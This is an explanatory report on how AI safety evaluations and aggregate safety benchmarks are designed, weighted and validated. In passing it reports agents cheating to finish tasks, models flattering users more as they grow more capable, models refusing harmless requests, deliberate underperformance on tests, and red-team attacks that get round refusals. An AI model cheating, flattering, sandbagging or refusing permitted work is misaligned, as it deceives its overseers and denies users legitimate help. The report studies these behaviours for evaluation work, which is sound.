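# Designing safety evaluations of AI models: threat models and aggregate benchmarks

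## What a safety evaluation is for, and two ways to begin one

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one, to inform a decision about the harm it could cause. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. The harms range from help with weapons or hacking to misbehaviour by the model itself when it works unsupervised.

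Results from different safety evaluations can be hard to compare. For example, two evaluations tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the testing company Gray Swan, attempts to get past the model's protections succeed 1.4% of the time on the chemical-weapons benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the same model, with its cyber safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

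Both findings hold, partly because chemistry and hacking are different subjects, but mainly because the testers asked different questions. Gray Swan attacked the protections around the model and counted how often they failed. The AI Security Institute switched protections off to see what the model could do without them, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in the abstract that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the simulation also had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

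### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The same split can appear within a single task. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of biological risk in several variants of one model checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) with different safeguards. One task was to evade the screening software that commercial DNA makers use to catch dangerous orders. The variant with no biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every request. So the model had the ability, but users of the product OpenAI meant to sell could not get access to it, at least by simply asking.

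A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when nothing holds it back, much as one might time a locksmith opening a lock. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, whatever it is able to do. For the locksmith, this would mean leaving an open cash drawer in the room and seeing whether any money is taken. A safeguard evaluation tests whether measures such as trained refusal, conversation filters or account monitoring keep a model's abilities from causing harm. This would be like calling the locksmith's firm, claiming to live at a neighbour's address, and seeing whether anyone asks for proof. One of these results cannot stand in for another, because a skilled locksmith may be honest, and an honest one may work for a firm that never checks who its customers are.

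GPT-6.2 Astra also has a propensity score. Gray Swan runs agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) through 25 scenarios of ordinary work, without attacking them, and counts how often they cheat to finish. This model cheated in 0.8% of runs. OpenAI also distinguishes safeguards from propensity in its reports on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the model's safeguards improved on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the model refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of attacks seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. On propensity, it reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within what its users had authorised.

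Propensities and safeguards overlap in places. Trained refusal is intended as a safeguard, but it is also a disposition the model acquires in training, like its other habits. A filter that runs as a separate program is more clearly a safeguard, since an evaluator can switch it off without changing the model. In practice, the two kinds of test differ in that a safeguard evaluation needs someone who wants the harm and asks for it, while a propensity evaluation examines what the model does when nobody has asked.

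### Where to start

One way to begin a safety evaluation is with the test items. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an exam. Because the questions and marking stay the same, evaluators can compare scores between models and over time. They can also average or weight results over many items or benchmarks to produce an aggregate score, a single number for each model. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, combines five evaluations to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Evaluators who begin this way design the test around items that every model can be given and scored on.

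An evaluation can also begin with the harm. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with the model's help or through its behaviour, and by what route. An example is "Criminals with little technical skill use a model to break into company networks and demand ransoms." A risk scenario makes the threat model concrete by naming the actor, target, means and period. In this case, four people might attack a regional hospital some time in the next twelve months, using a model they reach through stolen accounts. The evaluator works backwards from the scenario to identify what the model would have to be able to do, which protections would have to fail, and what observation would reveal either. The resulting test might be a simulated network, a trial with human volunteers or a list of questions.

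With either route, evaluators measure a proxy, something that stands in for the harm or ability of real concern, since they would not let anyone build a bioweapon to test for that risk. CSET shows how many steps can separate the proxy from the harm, using the concern that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One relevant outcome is that the model supplies sound laboratory protocols, which an evaluator can measure with a biology benchmark. Another is that the model's help improves a malicious person's plan, which calls for an uplift study, a comparison of how people do at a task with and without the model. Evaluators would still not know whether people could find a high-scoring model's information through a web search, or whether someone who planned faster with the model could carry out the plan.

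An evaluator who starts from test items can measure something early, but must then argue that the measurement tracks a harm. Starting from a threat model identifies the harm first, but it may be hard to find anything measurable that is close to that harm, and the resulting test may suit one scenario and little else.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches, and several recent benchmarks do. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts that specialists with doctoral-level training wrote and sorted into three tiers. The tiers run from harmless biology that everyone should have access to, up to topics that its makers think developers should restrict. SecureBio runs it regularly across a range of models, as its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes. BioTIER has the form of a benchmark, but a view about which biological knowledge is dangerous determined its contents. US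 government specialists informed the scope and question categories of DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem*. A test that began from a scenario can also work like a benchmark. The AI Security Institute tested three models on the same simulated network, and the difference between them is part of what made the result informative.

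### Decisions and their errors

The decision to release a model draws the most attention, and it is rarely a plain yes or no. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, treats evaluations before deployment as an input to the conditions of release and the design of safeguards. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For example, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated a matching set of protections.

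An evaluation can also lead a developer to strengthen a specific safeguard. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests to evade DNA screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. The filters would have caught these requests in the finished product. But attackers sometimes get around filters, and developers switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals matter as a second barrier. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests.

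People outside the developer also use evaluation results to make decisions. Artificial Analysis offers its index to users and decision-makers who are choosing a model. Legislators and regulators need evidence about which risks call for rules. Most risk management is still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Results also guide research. For example, the AI Security Institute built a series of harder simulated networks after another model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed an easier one in April 2026.

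An evaluation can mislead any of these people by missing a real danger or by raising a false alarm.

| Decision | Cost of a missed danger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A model that can help with serious harm reaches the public | A useful model comes late or not at all |
| Choice of safeguards | The route that matters stays open | Legitimate users meet refusals on harmless work |
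| Purchase | An organisation deploys a model that harms its users | The buyer settles for a weaker model or goes without |
| Regulation | A serious risk goes without rules | Ineffective rules become entrenched |
| Research priorities | Nobody works on a real hazard | Money and effort go to the wrong problem |

False alarms are easy to underrate because the harm is spread thinly across many people. SecureBio found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of BioTIER's benign prompts before the rate rose to 57% in early November 2026. In policy, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

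How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on the relative losses from a missed danger and a false alarm. Call these losses *M* and *F*, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Precaution has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, precaution is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1%. Nobody knows these losses that precisely for a biological attack, but the calculation explains why developers add safeguards when they merely cannot rule a danger out, and why a company buying a model to sort invoices might reasonably ask for stronger evidence before paying for another layer of protection.

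### From leaderboards to thresholds

Machine learning had benchmarks long before it had safety evaluations. In the 1980s the US defence research agency had rival speech-recognition teams work on shared data with shared scoring, and the practice spread. The ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, did the same for recognising objects in photographs, and a neural network's clear win in 2012 turned much of the field towards deep learning. GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, averaged scores on nine tasks into one number. Models passed its estimate of human performance in about a year, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019. Researchers came to measure progress by rank on a public leaderboard. Those who wanted to measure toxic or false output from language models used the same familiar method.

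Safety evaluations that start from a severe harm became common in AI mostly from 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and separately for a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. It also proposed that the results inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

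These frameworks depend on critical capabilities, meaning abilities without which a given risk scenario would be much less likely. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability, fixed in advance, at which a decision changes. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the coming Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2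 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the launch, has separate parts for capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling.

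## How an aggregate safety score is built and what it is good for

Evaluators build an aggregate safety score in six steps. They choose which harms to cover, write or collect test items, run each model on them, judge the answers, turn the judgements into rates, and combine the rates into one number. A different choice at any step can change which model ranks first.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a recent example of an aggregate safety score, launched on 1 December 2026 and covers 56 models. It is separate from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, combined five existing benchmarks and ran them on 24 language models.

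### Choosing the harms

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a taxonomy of risks it developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The index's first version covers only parts of cybersecurity and content, including hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

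The index left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. For example, a stalker and a court officer with papers to deliver might ask for a stranger's home address in exactly the same words. A benchmark needs an answer key, and where reasonable people dispute the key, a model's score partly measures whether the model agrees with the person who wrote the key. These omissions make the index narrow, so an employer who wants a model to sort job applications cannot learn from it whether the model discriminates.

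Other evaluators cover more risks. Kaiyom and colleagues included discrimination among their six categories, alongside violence, fraud, sexual content, harassment and deception. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety risks into 94 kinds, from privacy violations to AI systems that copy themselves.

A model's average score can differ greatly between benchmarks that cover different harms. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists xAI's Grok-4 at 0.84 out of 1 on HELM Safety but 0.40 on AIR-Bench, another benchmark on Stanford's HELM platform. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored similarly on both, with 0.98 and 0.93. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so the choice of harms may not explain the whole gap, but someone who saw only one of these averages would get a very different impression of Grok-4 depending on which one it was.

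### Writing and collecting the items

If every request were harmful, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Evaluators therefore add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI benchmark that is the source of one of the Index's components, contains 500 expert-written prompts that seek help with threats to national security and public safety. According to Scale Labs, each has a benign counterpart. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency. The model should help the analyst summarise public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, but decline if the analyst asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise.

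Reusing existing test items takes less work than writing new ones. For example, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety comes from a set of 38,961 attacks that red-teamers had aimed at earlier Anthropic models. The leaderboard data contain 995 items from that set, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*.

The Index mixes the two methods. Four components adapt public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get round refusals. Such tricks affect some models much more than others. When Tong and colleagues added five attack methods to their benchmark, the safety rankings changed substantially, and Llama models that had looked robust under direct requests failed far more often. Some leaderboards, such as Gray Swan's,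 measure resistance to attack separately.

### Running the models and judging the answers

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, so the test includes any filters on that service. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, who would face the filters on a proprietary service but could leave them out when running an open-weight model. The Index therefore compares protected products with models without filters. That is reasonable for judging what an attacker could get, but it understates the protection available to a company that plans to add its own filter to an open-weight model.

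Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so software judges most of them. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs more than 20 safety benchmarks with three kinds of judge. For some benchmarks, it uses the original scoring script. For others, it searches for keywords, which is fast but can misjudge answers, for example when a model apologises and then helps anyway. A language model judges the answers that simple rules cannot handle.

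Model judges need precise instructions. In FORTRESS, a panel of language models applies a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions specific to each prompt. Judges can also fail on the most important cases. *HELM Benchmark*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that some judge models in HELM Safety refused to grade harmful text or ignored the scoring format, particularly when the answer was very unsafe.

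Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different procedures. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, originally came with 16 methods of attack and its own judge. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard puts each request to the model directly and uses a different judge. A HarmBench score from HELM is therefore not comparable with one from the original procedure, although both are legitimate measurements.

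### From judgements to one number

The judgements yield two rates. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. An evaluator must then decide how to average over benchmarks and how to weigh the two rates against each other.

HELM Safety's published averages match a plain mean, in which each of the five benchmarks counts for a fifth. Weighting every item in the original collections equally would instead give 59% of the weight to BBQ, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, and about 0.1% to SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 items.

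Even with equal weights, the benchmarks on which scores vary most have the most influence on how models compare. In the Future of Life Institute's figures for six models, every model scored at least 0.92 on four of the five benchmarks, while scores on the fifth, HarmBench, ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. HarmBench alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the aggregate scores of GPT-5 and Grok-4.

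An average can also hide a severe weakness. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports mean safety scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The average of those two scores is 60%, which is far from both.

Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones in a refusal-weighted mean, which gives refusals priority because the harms it covers are so grave. The choice of weight can determine which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. If *w* is the weight on refusal, a model with refusal rate *r* and compliance rate *c* scores *wr* + (1 − *w*)*c*.

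| Weight on refusal | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 89.5 | 96.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.70 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 70.0 |
| 0.82 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| 0.90 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 90.0 |

Model B leads by seven points with equal weights, and model A leads by almost two when refusal has a weight of 0.9. The order changes at a refusal weight of 18/22, or about 0.82, because A is 4 points better on refusal and 18 points worse on compliance. The last column shows that a heavy weight on refusal gives a useless model a respectable score. A weighted harmonic mean would avoid this because it falls to zero when either rate does.

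Choosing a sensible weight is hard without knowing who will use the model. Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects in a year, 100 of them harmful. Model A would answer one harmful request and refuse 1,980 harmless ones. Model B would answer five and refuse 198. Choosing A would prevent four harmful answers but add 1,782 refusals of harmless requests, or about 446 for each harmful answer prevented. That could be well worth it if the harmful requests concern nerve agents, but absurd if the worst of them would produce an offensive joke. The weighted score does not account for how common harmful requests are, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately and apply a weight that suits the intended use. When one model is better on both rates, the weight does not matter.

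### The case for a standard score

Before HELM Safety, anyone who wanted to compare the safety of two developers' models usually lacked the data. Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of the 24 models they tested already had published results on HELM Safety's five benchmarks. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark had a full evaluation, and GPT-4o had none. Plenty of tests existed. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators of leading models were using only 12 by March 2024.

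Developers that did publish safety results tended to choose a narrow set of benchmarks, different for each developer. Outside evaluations were often no easier to use. The UK's AI Security Institute, then under an earlier name, had reported on five models without naming them, and other researchers could not corroborate private evaluators' findings. Kaiyom and colleagues argue that standardised public reporting is vital for understanding the risks of language models. They therefore ran the same tests on every model and published the whole table of results, along with the prompts and answers behind it.

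This means developers cannot leave out the benchmarks on which their models do badly. Stanford ran HarmBench on Grok-4, so the model's score of 0.40 is public regardless of what xAI would have chosen to publish. Developers can still train their models for a well-known benchmark.

Standard scores are also cheap enough to repeat. The first HELM evaluation, a broad test of 30 models in 2022, took about 17 million queries, $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 GPU-hours. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, can recover its score on several individual benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. A trial with human volunteers or a new simulated company network takes much more work per result.

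Repeating a benchmark can show when a new release is worse than the old one. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. They also found that attacks on basic content safety succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash Preview than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who knew only that the newer models were more capable could not have predicted either result.

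Tracking a trend, however, requires someone to keep running the test. HELM Safety grew to 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, and its latest version, 1.17.0, came out on 24 November 2025. On 1 June 2026, the HELM project went into maintenance mode. Volunteers keep the software and existing leaderboards available, but HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations to the leaderboards. Artificial Analysis maintains a live leaderboard for its own index. The Center for AI Safety launched a dashboard in 2025 that ranks models by their average score on a set of risk benchmarks, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

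The most ambitious argument for standard scores is that developers improve what others measure. Scale AI's work on NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models provides some evidence for this. Further training cut one model's risk score on FORTRESS from 25.8 to 15.3 when the model reasoned before answering, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Scale AI built both the benchmark and some of the training data, so the result is weaker evidence of safety on requests written by others.

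Scale AI's results also show how the choice of weight could affect training. The first stage brought the risk score down to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it by another 5.5 points but added 4.5 points of refusals. If 100 minus the risk score is used as the refusal rate, the later stages improve a weighted score only when the weight on refusal is above 0.45. A developer who trains to raise a leaderboard score will therefore stop at a different point depending on the weight the leaderboard's makers chose.

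A standard can also draw attention to neglected harms. The taxonomy behind the Index includes profiling, which means sorting people by guessed traits such as religion. Scale AI picked areas where open models scored poorly or no public benchmark existed, and it built a new profiling test with 260 requests and a lawful version of each. After training that took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186, a Nemotron model declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It also declined 54% of requests in two areas of harm that the training data had not covered.

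### Decisions a score can support

An aggregate score is most useful to someone choosing among existing models. A retailer adding a chat assistant to its website probably doesn't have the staff or money to study every model from scratch. It might compare ten candidates, drop those that readily answer harmful requests, and test two or three of the rest more closely with its own customers' questions. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies in a similar position, which combines a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls.

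A score is also enough to decide what to investigate next. If a developer's new version drops ten points on a benchmark, the developer has good reason to delay the update until it finds the cause. A research funder that sees every model do badly in one category can fund work on it. If the tests have stayed the same, journalists and regulators can use several years of results to check a developer's general claim that its models are becoming safer. In each case, a mistaken score wastes some time or money, and a closer look can correct the mistake.

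A good rank does not establish that a model is safe enough to release, because one model would rank first even if every available model would help with a serious attack. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems from Poor to Excellent, generally by comparison with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade means low risk relative to that reference, within the hazards tested, and does not mean the system is free of risk.

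## What safety scores measure when they are checked

An employer who consults a bias benchmark wants models with better scores to be less biased. Whether they are depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the attribute it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who held that the question of construct validity arises whenever nobody can measure an attribute directly. Bias and honesty are such attributes, since no instrument measures them the way a tape measure measures height.

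Researchers can still check a benchmark against other benchmarks. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests should rank the models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. A test of refusal and a test of school mathematics should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. Researchers usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

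### Safety scores and general ability

Some safety benchmarks rank models much as a test of general ability would. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. It rescaled the benchmarks to the same average and spread, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper used it as each model's capabilities score, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

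| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
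| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top three rows track general ability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. A developer who trained a larger model could expect better scores on them and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were open to it. Sycophancy scores got worse as capability increased, because more capable models flattered users more. The WMDP figure follows almost by definition, because a model loses points for each dangerous question it answers correctly.

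A scoring rule can also make a safety score reflect general ability without evaluators noticing. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 95% sure and right 95% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.05 and 0.24. They differ because the Brier score adds to the calibration error a term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

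Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin toss would be unrelated to capability, but they would also be unrelated to safety. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings can easily correlate at up to about 0.4 in either direction by chance, so the middle rows of the table are hard to tell from zero. A high correlation also does not make a property unimportant. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case the problem will probably shrink as models improve and safety researchers can work on something else. Safety training is a possible confounder, because later models may have had more of it as well as more ability, and a correlation across released models cannot separate the two.

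*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later replication, and it is broader. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it, so they are not limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues tested.

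Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions, including a BBQ item that states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

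Scores on tests of behaviour seem to correlate less with ability than scores on tests of knowledge do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures what models tend to do with dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality rating on a public leaderboard. Ren and colleagues had suggested the same distinction but cautioned against trusting it without measurement.

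Small samples are a hazard for all such work. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for agents and found that an apparent trade-off disappeared when they included more models. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions seemed worse at declining harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

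### Several traits under one name

An average over safety benchmarks is easiest to interpret if safety is roughly one trait, so that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with 192 models and eight benchmarks, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each test item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

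*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The chance rises with ability, more steeply on items with high discrimination. When one model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below, their chances of passing are 88% and 12% if the item's discrimination is 2. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less well. "Ability" here means only a disposition to give the rewarded response, which on a benchmark of harmful requests is usually a refusal.

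Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the eight abilities, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They concede that they cannot clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three, but one is plainly too few. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

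The benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to the grouping. Five of the eight test refusal of harmful requests, but only three of those five fell under refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer went with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench went with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the two scored by searching the answers for set phrases, whereas language models judge the answers for every benchmark in the refusal group. Some of the grouping may therefore come from the scoring method. Desai and colleagues' results give a reason to suspect this, because in a subset of their benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

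The factor for refusal strictness reflects a trade-off between benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). Averaging the eight benchmarks equally would give five-eighths of the weight to refusing harmful requests and one-eighth to answering harmless ones, so a model could raise its score by refusing more requests of both kinds.

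Desai and colleagues found the same opposition, but *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) did not. Across its 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones correlated at −0.03. One likely reason is that harmful compliance varied much less between those models, with several close to zero, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The study does show that the trade-off is only a tendency, which developers can escape. One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests yet still complied with about 12% of harmful ones.

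It is still uncertain whether an overall average would rank models consistently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how stable a model's rank would be if the benchmark and the software around the model changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is based on five models, and the plausible range is 0 to 0.88. That range is too wide to show that an average is unreliable or to justify basing a deployment decision on one.

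The item-response formula also explains how ten items can replace hundreds. The information an item gives about a model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. Such an item gives about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating one that the model passes 98% of the time. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative item next. Using ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, and at 50 items a random selection recovered the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The same statistics can help detect a model that underperforms on purpose. However, a short test has the same flaws as the long one,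 because it only predicts the long one's score.

### Saturation, and a close look at HarmBench

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item, so its scores no longer separate the models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety. Models with similar scores near the ceiling can still differ widely in how often they fail. On the 1,000 items in that test, a model at 0.957 fails 43 times and a model at 0.999 fails once, which could matter a great deal if the failures are serious. A saturated benchmark can still catch a new version that has become much worse, but it can't rank good models well because their order depends on a handful of items.

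*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety's results for 81 models. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly measure a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation to study. It also accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 in HELM Safety's averages.

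HarmBench contains three kinds of request: direct requests for something harmful (standard), requests set inside a longer scenario (contextual), and requests to reproduce protected text (copyright). Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest, once assuming that each model has a single refusal ability and once assuming that it has a separate ability for each kind of request. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual result.

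The three-ability version reached a log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the strongest one-ability version, which allows every model some minimum chance of passing each item. The standard one-ability version reached 0.470, but comparing against it would overstate the improvement, because even a simpler one-ability formula reached 0.330. A log-loss of 0.258 is equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 77% every time, and 0.322 corresponds to 72%. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five ways of splitting the data.

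Much of the advantage of using two abilities instead of one comes from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it classifies a request as dangerous. Without those items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293, or roughly 76% against 75%). HarmBench without its copyright items is therefore much closer to measuring a single ability, although the standard and contextual requests do not measure exactly the same thing.

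Mixing different harms in one score can put models in an absurd order. Of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that reproduced every copyrighted text on request but refused everything else would pass 75% of the items. A model that helped with every chemical and biological request but refused everything else would pass 86%, and so would rank as safer.

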